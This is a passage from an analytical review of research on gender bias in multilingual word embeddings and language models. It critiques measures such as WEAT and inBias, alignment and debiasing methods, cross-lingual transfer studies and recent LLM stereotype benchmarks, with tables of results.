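| Shift only | 0.31 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.677 | 0.426 |
| Debias English, then align | 3.57 | 0.001 | 0.292 | 0.678 | 0.386 |
| Hybrid | 0.31 | 0.733 | 0.345 | 0.640 | 0.295 |

The Spanish figure's fall from 3.69 to 0.31 is large, but the method itself produces part of it, since the shift makes the pairs symmetrical along a direction closely related to the one the test uses. The French figure fell from 2.34 to 0.24. These figures are sums over 58 occupations in Spanish and 23 in French. Per occupation, the original asymmetry was larger in French (about 0.10) than in Spanish (about 0.06).

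Zhou and colleagues credited only the hybrid with making the difference insignificant. But the simple shift gives the same modified WEAT value to four decimals in both languages, and its p-values (0.113 in Spanish, 0.147 in French) are not significant either. The hybrid could hardly have done better than the shift on this measure, because an orthogonal alignment preserves every cosine between Spanish words. Debiasing English before the alignment should therefore make almost no difference within Spanish, and in the table that step alone lowers the score only from 3.69 to 3.57.

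These p-values are also probably uninformative. Suppose the masculine forms sum to $P$ and the feminine forms to $-Q$. The statistic is then $|P-Q|$, the absolute value of the total over all the words. A permutation test divides the same words into two new sets, which leaves the total unchanged. If the two new sums have opposite signs, the statistic is again exactly $|P-Q|$, and if they have the same sign, it can't be larger. So if Zhou and colleagues divided the words as WEAT does, p depends on how their program counted ties. That may be why the same statistic is reported with p-values of both 0.113 and 0.733.

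The translation test is better evidence, and the hybrid did well on it. It cut the Spanish gap from 0.487 to 0.295, compared with 0.426 for the shift alone. About 70% of the narrowing came from better feminine answers and the rest from worse masculine ones. A large gap remains, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged. In French, the gap fell from 0.489 to 0.327. The side effects were small. Ordinary English-to-Spanish word translation rose from 79.2% to 80.7%, and agreement with human similarity ratings barely changed.

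### What symmetry misses, and whether rarity explains the gap

A symmetrical pair can still be stereotyped. Suppose both "enfermero" and "enfermera" had an association of −0.20, so that even the masculine word leaned feminine. The score would be 0 because it compares only the absolute sizes of the two associations. The shift formula would detect this case. The score would also be 0 if both words for "nurse" were close to words for caring and both words for "engineer" were close to words for technical skill. Summing over occupations hides more bias, since a pair with a strong masculine lean can cancel one with a strong feminine lean.

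Zhou and colleagues accepted that their method might leave bias behind, as Gonen and Goldberg had found for English. They could not check this with the clustering test used for English, because masculine and feminine words cluster by grammatical gender anyway.

Asymmetry can also arise without a stereotype about the occupation. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so "abogados" can mean lawyers of both sexes. Some of the closeness between "abogado" and "lawyer" is therefore correct translation. Feminine forms may also be rarer, which leaves less data for learning their embeddings.

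There is good evidence that feminine references to people are rarer than masculine ones in Spanish text. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label nouns and pronouns in samples from four Spanish text collections. Masculine references to people outnumbered feminine ones by about 4 to 1 in European Parliament debates and by 5 or 6 to 1 in news. They counted masculine plurals for mixed groups as masculine and included all words for people, not just occupations.

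Rare forms also translate badly. In *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) tested word translation with Wikipedia fastText vectors. Accuracy from Catalan to Portuguese was 83% for the 10,000 most common words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. Rare verb forms translated badly even when the verb was common. Rarity is therefore a plausible cause of the translation gap, although the study did not compare masculine and feminine nouns.

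It is less clear that rarity explains why feminine forms lean further from neutral. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled the words of English Wikipedia, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context. Common words still leaned male. Rare words leaned female in GloVe, which would fit the Spanish pattern, but slightly male in word2vec, whose training method is closer to fastText's. None of these studies compared pairs whose masculine and feminine forms are equally common, which would be the obvious test.

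### Who and what the method leaves out

Zhou and colleagues covered only masculine and feminine noun classes, while German has three classes and some languages have many more. They left out occupations with a single form, such as French "médecin" (doctor), which is one reason the French list has only 23 entries. A symmetry score can't be computed for these occupations because it compares two forms, even though the lack of a feminine form is itself an asymmetry. Zhou and colleagues left tests on real applications, such as machine translation, to future work.

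They also treated people's gender as binary, following earlier research. A score based on whether male and female forms mirror each other can't account for people who are neither. Chang later worked on this gap with Ovalle and colleagues in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2025), a study of harms to transgender and nonbinary people. They found that training language models on human preferences can amplify stigmatizing language the models had already learned, and that popular bias tests miss such harms.

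### Is one grammatical direction enough?

Zhou and colleagues' construction assumes that a single direction captures grammatical gender. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) gave early reason to doubt this in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* They compared pairs of inanimate Italian nouns and found that the average cosine was 0.442 for pairs that shared a gender and 0.385 for pairs that did not. In English, the difference between the same two groups was only 0.009. Hard debiasing set every Italian noun's projection on the gender direction to zero, but removed only 17% of the amount by which the Italian gap exceeded the English one.

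They had much more success changing the text before training. Converting the words around each noun to a single gender, while leaving the noun itself alone, closed 92% of the Italian gap. Reducing the surrounding words to their dictionary forms closed all of the German gap. Both methods needed careful work with language-specific software, since a naive conversion to masculine closed only 35% of the gap in Italian.

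Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, worked on already trained embeddings instead. They trained a linear classifier to tell masculine from feminine inanimate nouns, removed the direction it used from the embeddings, and trained it again. Its accuracy started above 96% in all five languages and still averaged 75% after one round, so they repeated the process until it fell to 50%, which is chance. The table gives WEAT effect sizes before and after this process. Positive values in the last two columns mean that the embeddings associate men with science or career and women with humanities or family.

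| Language | Noun gender with male and female words | Science and humanities | Career and family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.82 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 |
| German | 1.55 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Italian | 1.79 → 0.58 | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
| Polish | 1.85 → 1.34 | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 |
| Spanish | 1.83 → 1.23 | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 |

Every stereotype score rose, which suggests that grammar had been masking stereotypes. Some of the masking came from the word lists, which had more masculine nouns for the humanities than for science. The science results remain weak, and only the German one is significant after the correction. In Spanish and Polish, noun gender was still strongly associated with male and female words, even though the classifier did no better than chance. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan concluded that they had only partly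 separated the two kinds of gender in those languages, and said future methods should consider factors such as word frequency.

The 75% figure is a problem for Zhou and colleagues' semantic direction. They subtracted only one grammatical direction, so some grammatical gender probably remains in the direction they called semantic.

### From static vectors to contextualized ones

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, applied the idea to BERT-style models of Spanish and French. They compared three ways of finding the grammatical direction from nearly 6,000 nouns for things in each language: linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a linear classifier, and the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors. In their view, subtracting a good direction should remove the gender difference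 between nouns for things but keep the difference between pairs like "actor" and "actriz" (actress).

| Method | Noun difference removed | Occupation difference kept | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear classifier | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, so a low value on either part lowers it sharply. The paper defines the two parts in conflicting ways. Its equations subtract the grammatical direction from each vector and then measure what remains along that same direction, which is always zero. Under this definition, every method would remove all of the noun difference, keep none of the occupation difference, and get a combined score of 0. A later passage measures the noun difference along the semantic direction instead. The published numbers are not all 0 and 1,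 so they presumably come from something like the second definition.

Even then, the comparison favors the difference of averages. Removing the direction between two group averages gives both groups the same average along every direction, including the semantic one. If Xiao and Li measured the gap between averages, a score near 1 on nouns is almost guaranteed, and 0.930 on held-out nouns is unsurprising. LDA doesn't guarantee equal averages because it also accounts for the spread within each group. Equal averages are still a reasonable goal, so the result is a fair argument for the simpler method, but it isn't evidence that this method found a more accurate grammatical direction. LDA also kept more of the occupation difference.

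Xiao and Li also concluded that short, neutral template sentences give a better direction than natural sentences from Wikipedia. Unweighted templates were better than unweighted natural sentences at removing the noun difference in all six combinations of language and model, by at most 0.016. On the combined score, their main measure, each type did better in three of the six combinations.

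## Bias in multilingual embeddings and in models transferred between languages

Zhou and colleagues aligned Spanish with English, the usual target space. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao and colleagues also tried other targets, aligning English, Spanish, German and French fastText vectors with one another in every combination and measuring the bias in each result. They then trained classifiers on the aligned vectors and compared the classifiers' accuracy for men and women.

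### A score without a gender direction

For each language, Zhao and colleagues collected 257 pairs of masculine and feminine occupation words, and ten pairs of gender words such as "él" and "ella". They defined the distance between an occupation word $w$ and a set of gender words $S$ as

$$\operatorname{dis}(w,S)=\operatorname{mean}_{s\in S}\,\bigl(1-\cos(w,s)\bigr)$$

Their score, inBias, takes the masculine form's distance from the male words $S_M$ and the feminine form's distance from the female words $S_F$, and averages the difference over all $N$ pairs:

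$$\text{inBias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\operatorname{dis}(m_i,S_M)-\operatorname{dis}(f_i,S_F)\bigr|$$

Suppose "enfermero" has an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the male words, and "enfermera" has an average of 0.55 with the female words. The distances are 0.60 and 0.45, so the pair contributes the difference, 0.15. A word with only one form, like "nurse", serves as both the male and the female form, so its contribution is the absolute value of its WEAT association.

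The inBias score needs no gender direction because it compares each form only with words of its own gender. "Enfermero" shares its grammatical gender with the male words and "enfermera" with the female ones, so the effect of grammar should roughly cancel. Zhou and colleagues had to estimate two directions to separate out that effect. However, inBias never compares a form with words of the other gender, so the pair could score 0 even if "enfermero" were closer to "ella" than to "él".

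The English average also combines pairs that have gender in their meaning, such as "waiter" and "waitress", with words like "doctor" and "teacher". The first group averages 0.1138 and the second 0.0477. These figures imply that slightly over half the English pairs are in the first group, so inBias depends more on them than on stereotypes about doctors or teachers.

### Does the target space change the bias?

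The table gives inBias for each language in its original space (in italics) and after alignment. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Language | English space | Spanish space | German space | French space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | *0.0830* | 0.0639* | 0.0699* | 0.0628* |
| Spanish | 0.0889* | *0.0803* | 0.0634* | 0.0642* |
| German | 0.1124 | 0.0716* | *0.1079* | 0.0805* |
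| French | 0.1027 | 0.0768* | 0.0782* | *0.0940* |

All nine alignments to Spanish, German or French lowered the bias score, by 16% to 34%. The three alignments to English raised it, but only the increase for Spanish was significant. Zhao and colleagues concluded that aligning to a language with grammatical gender reduces bias and aligning to English increases it.

Their own test with Turkish is hard to reconcile with this. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and its pronoun "o" means "he", "she" or "it". Yet aligning English to Turkish lowered the English score by 28.7%, from 0.0830 to 0.0592, a larger fall than with any of the three gendered languages. Translation accuracy was only 53%, compared with 79% to 83% for the other three. A map that fails to put words near their translations may also blur the differences that inBias measures, so the score can fall even as the embeddings get worse.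 But poor alignment can't explain every fall. Spanish words translated into French slightly more accurately than into English (87% against 86%), and the Spanish score still fell by 20% in the French space.

The alignment procedure is another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues downloaded ready-made vectors for the English space but ran the other alignments themselves and changed some settings. All ten of those alignments, including the Turkish one, lowered the score. Comparing English with the gendered languages therefore also means comparing two sets of alignments.

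If the score compares Spanish occupations with Spanish gender words, as in the paper's examples, the maps must also have stretched the vectors, because an orthogonal map would have left inBias unchanged. Unlike the WEAT effect size, inBias does not correct for the overall spread of the cosines. A map that shrank every difference between cosines by a fifth would lower the score by a fifth, even if the association between "nurse" and "she" stayed the same relative to other words. Zhao and colleagues did not test for this effect.

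Words whose meaning includes gender account for most of the fall in the English score, including about four-fifths of it in the Spanish space. When Zhao and colleagues started from hard-debiased English, the score for the other words rose from 0.0126 to 0.0201 in the Spanish space and to 0.0269 in the German space. Alignment had partly undone the debiasing for the words that debiasing was meant to help. The overall score fell in the Spanish and French spaces but rose from 0.0501 to 0.0524 in the German space.

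In an earlier study, *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) measured associations across languages. They translated WEAT into six languages and built 21 bilingual spaces with orthogonal maps. When they took target words from one language and attribute words from the other, the bias generally fell between the levels of the two languages. For example, English averaged 1.56 and Turkish 0.88, and combining them gave 1.20 or 1.41, depending on which language supplied the targets. But all six combinations with Croatian attribute words scored below both languages. The results are also limited as evidence about gender bias specifically, because half of the tests covered other topics, such as flowers and insects.

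### Predicting occupations from biographies

To see whether the target space affects a system's behaviour, Zhao and colleagues collected short biographies by searching web pages for sentences of the form "NAME is an OCCUPATION". They gathered 82,863 in Spanish, 59,490 in French and 12,976 in German, and used an existing set of 397,907 for English. Men outnumber women by 1.2 to 1 in English and by between 2.5 and 3.5 to 1 in the other languages.

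The classifier was a neural network that processed each biography in both directions, using fixed fastText vectors, to predict the person's occupation. Zhao and colleagues first removed names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr." They don't mention removing gendered inflected words such as "nacida" (the feminine form of "born"), so the Spanish text probably still revealed many people's gender.

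They computed the classifier's accuracy separately for men and women in each occupation, took the absolute difference, and averaged it over occupations. Because the differences are absolute, the average doesn't show which gender the classifier is more accurate for. If it were 10 points more accurate for women than men among nurses and 10 points less accurate for women among surgeons, the average would be 10, the same as if it were 10 points more accurate for women in both occupations. The table shows the average gaps when training and testing used the same language.

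| Biographies | Original vectors | English space | Debiased English space | Spanish space | German space | French space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7.26 | – | 6.09 | 6.72 | 6.37 | 5.87 |
| Spanish | 6.56 | 7.13 | 5.61 | – | 5.51 | 4.32 |
| German | 10.42 | 15.41 | 6.54 | 9.51 | – | 10.43 |
| French | 11.58 | 12.96 | 10.84 | 11.23 | 12.07 | – |

Aligning to English gave the largest gap for all three other languages. Aligning to a gendered language usually reduced the gap, but it rose from 11.58 to 12.07 when French was aligned to German and didn't change when German was aligned to French. Zhao and colleagues wrote that aligning to a gendered language reduces bias more than aligning to debiased English. That holds for Spanish, but debiased English gave the smallest gap for German and French.

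Zhao and colleagues reported no significance tests for these gaps. Because the gaps are calculated from absolute differences, chance differences can't cancel out, and even a fair classifier would show a gap. Nearly all the German percentages are consistent with a test set of 152 women and 386 men. If those people were spread evenly over ten occupations, a classifier with 55% accuracy for everyone would show a gap of about 12 points by chance. The German results are therefore very weak evidence. The Spanish test set was several times larger, so chance has less effect on the Spanish results.

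### Transfer, and the advice on target spaces

To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on one language and then fine-tuned it on 20% of the data from another. To remove the bias of the text, so that any remaining gap would reflect the vectors, they repeated the experiment after duplicating biographies in the training data until each occupation had about as many men as women. The table shows transfer from English to Spanish.

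| Shared space | Training data | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Original | 41.7% | 2.83 |
| Spanish | Original | 34.2% | 3.49 |
| English | Balanced | 39.2% | 7.97 |
| Spanish | Balanced | 35.7% | 4.53 |
| German | Balanced | 34.1% | 4.07 |
| French | Balanced | 37.6% | 4.87 |
| Multilingual BERT | Original | 66.6% | 5.48 |

With English as the target space, balancing raised the gap from 2.83 to 7.97. Removing bias from the text should have lowered the gap if that bias simply added to the bias from the vectors. The two biases may have partly cancelled each other in the original data, or the small original gap may have been due to chance. In transfer from English to German, balancing instead lowered the gap in the English space from 16.52 to 10.65.

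Zhao and colleagues advised choosing an embedding space aligned to a gendered language. Their results on balanced data support this well. In transfer between English and the other three languages, in both directions, a gendered space had a smaller gap than the English space in 17 of 18 comparisons, although these are not independent because they reuse the same data. On the original data, a gendered space had a smaller gap in only three of six comparisons. Someone who follows the advice without also balancing the training text therefore has little reason to expect a smaller gap. Using a gendered space can also lower accuracy, as in the table above.

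Multilingual BERT is a single network trained on text in many languages, so its vectors share a space from the start and nobody has to choose an alignment target. In English-to-Spanish transfer it was far more accurate than the static vectors, but its gap between men and women was larger (5.48 versus 2.83). These gaps are hard to compare, because a classifier that gets an occupation wrong for nearly everyone can't show much difference between men and women in that occupation.

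A fairer comparison is between multilingual BERT after transfer and the same model trained directly on the target language. Transfer from English raised the gap from 4.16 to 5.48 in Spanish, from 4.89 to 7.51 in German, and from 8.75 to 8.97 in French. This is the paper's most direct evidence that transfer adds bias, though the French difference is tiny and there is little German data.

Reducing bias in jointly trained models requires changing the training or the model itself. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) compares debiasing methods that use one language with methods that combine several. In German and Spanish, gender-swapping text in a single language had inconsistent effects on gender bias in multilingual BERT, while some of the multilingual methods consistently reduced it.

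### Does transfer import bias?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested separately how multilingual pre-training and English supervision affect bias. For English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, they compared systems that rated text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The first system in each language used a BERT model pre-trained on that language, then trained on product reviews in the same language. The second used multilingual BERT with the same reviews, so any change in bias came from multilingual pre-training. The third used multilingual BERT with only English reviews, so any further change came from the English supervision.

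They measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". A fair system gives both the same rating. Because bias varied a lot between training runs, they trained each model five times and used the majority vote.

The transferred systems had more gender bias than the single-language systems in English, Japanese and Chinese, but less in Spanish and German. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this split. They reasoned that pre-training mixes information between languages, which adds gender information to languages with little gender agreement and dilutes it in languages with a lot. Random guesses about the direction would have been right for all five languages only 3% of the time. But the five languages differ in many ways besides grammar, and only two of them have strong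 gender agreement.

The Japanese system went from almost no bias to a clear bias against men, so more bias doesn't always mean more bias against women. In Chinese, the average bias stayed about as large but changed direction, and the transferred system jumped between very positive and very negative ratings more often. Multilingual pre-training caused most of the change in gender bias in every language except Chinese, where the English reviews caused most of it.

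The result for English also limits how widely the earlier advice applies. Zhao and colleagues found less bias in English vectors after aligning them to gendered languages, but English became more biased in a model pre-trained jointly with such languages. The tasks and measures differ, so the findings don't contradict each other, but mixing English with gendered languages clearly doesn't always reduce bias.

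### Large language models

Research on multilingual models has grown quickly since then. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 92 studied sexism, 74 tested no way of reducing bias, and only eight measured performance on a practical task such as classification. Translating English tests also causes grammatical problems. "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence in Finnish, while "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" can become French sentences that differ in half their words.

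The largest comparison by number of languages, *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), relies on such translations. It tested 24 models in 30 European languages. The strongest stereotypes were the same everywhere, including that women are beautiful and empathetic and that men are leaders. Larger models had stronger stereotypes. Xiao and Li objected that the test treats grammatical gender as if it were semantic gender, which adds noise in inflected languages.

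Whether grammatical gender matters may depend on the model. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, had three small open models write about 350,000 bedtime stories in eight languages. The prompts came from a parent and varied the child's gender and the family's nationality, religion and class. Another model listed the adjectives describing each main character. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adjectives in stories for boys and girls differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Qwen-3-8B, the difference was about the same in both groups. Adjectives in the first group change form with gender, which could inflate the difference, but this should have affected Qwen's stories too.

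Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, compared six models with people. They told the models that a company had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had the models fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about the candidate, 400 times for each sex and language. The table shows the difference between women and men in emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality, in Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores). The human figures come from people's descriptions of themselves.

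| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

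Choi and colleagues reported that the three American models amplify stereotypes in other languages, most of all Claude in Korean, at five times the human figure. But only Claude's own figures rose outside English. GPT-5.2's fell from 1.76 in English to 0.93 in Korean, but its ratio to the human figure rose from 1.8 to 2.3 because the difference among South Koreans is much smaller than among Americans. Choi and colleagues also cautioned that a model's ratings of a stranger and people's ratings of themselves measure different things. The spread in people's ratings reflects different personalities, while the spread in a model's ratings reflects variation between repeated answers to one prompt, so a model that answers very consistently can get a large d from a small difference in ratings.

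Their comparison of individual questions does not use the human baseline. For Claude, the emotionality questions with the largest gender differences in English were much the same in Japanese (a rank correlation of 0.83) but not in Korean (0.26). The Korean figure is imprecise because there were only 16 questions, but it suggests that a test in English can fail to show which stereotypes a model applies in another language.

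Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for shared stereotypes inside three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences in English, Chinese, German and Filipino that covered seven kinds of bias, including gender. One example was "___ are always too sensitive about things." For each language, they identified the 500 neurons that contributed most to a preference for the stereotyped answer ("women" in this example) over the alternative ("men").

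Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons, which Gamboa and colleagues read as a sign that bias in each language is largely separate. But the overlap is far above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 400,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only about 0.1%. Some of what produces bias in one language therefore also produces it in another. Overlap was lowest for pairs with Filipino, which they attributed to Filipino's small share of the training text. But their Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, and that alone could have lowered the overlap.

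Switching off the identified neurons lowered the bias score on a separate question-answering test by 22% in Gemma, 26% in Olmo and 85% in Llama. Accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, by 4.4, 1.5 and 10.3 points respectively. A model that guesses at random picks stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often and gets a bias score of zero, so some of Llama's large improvement may come from damage to the model. The same doubt applies to the English vectors aligned to Turkish.
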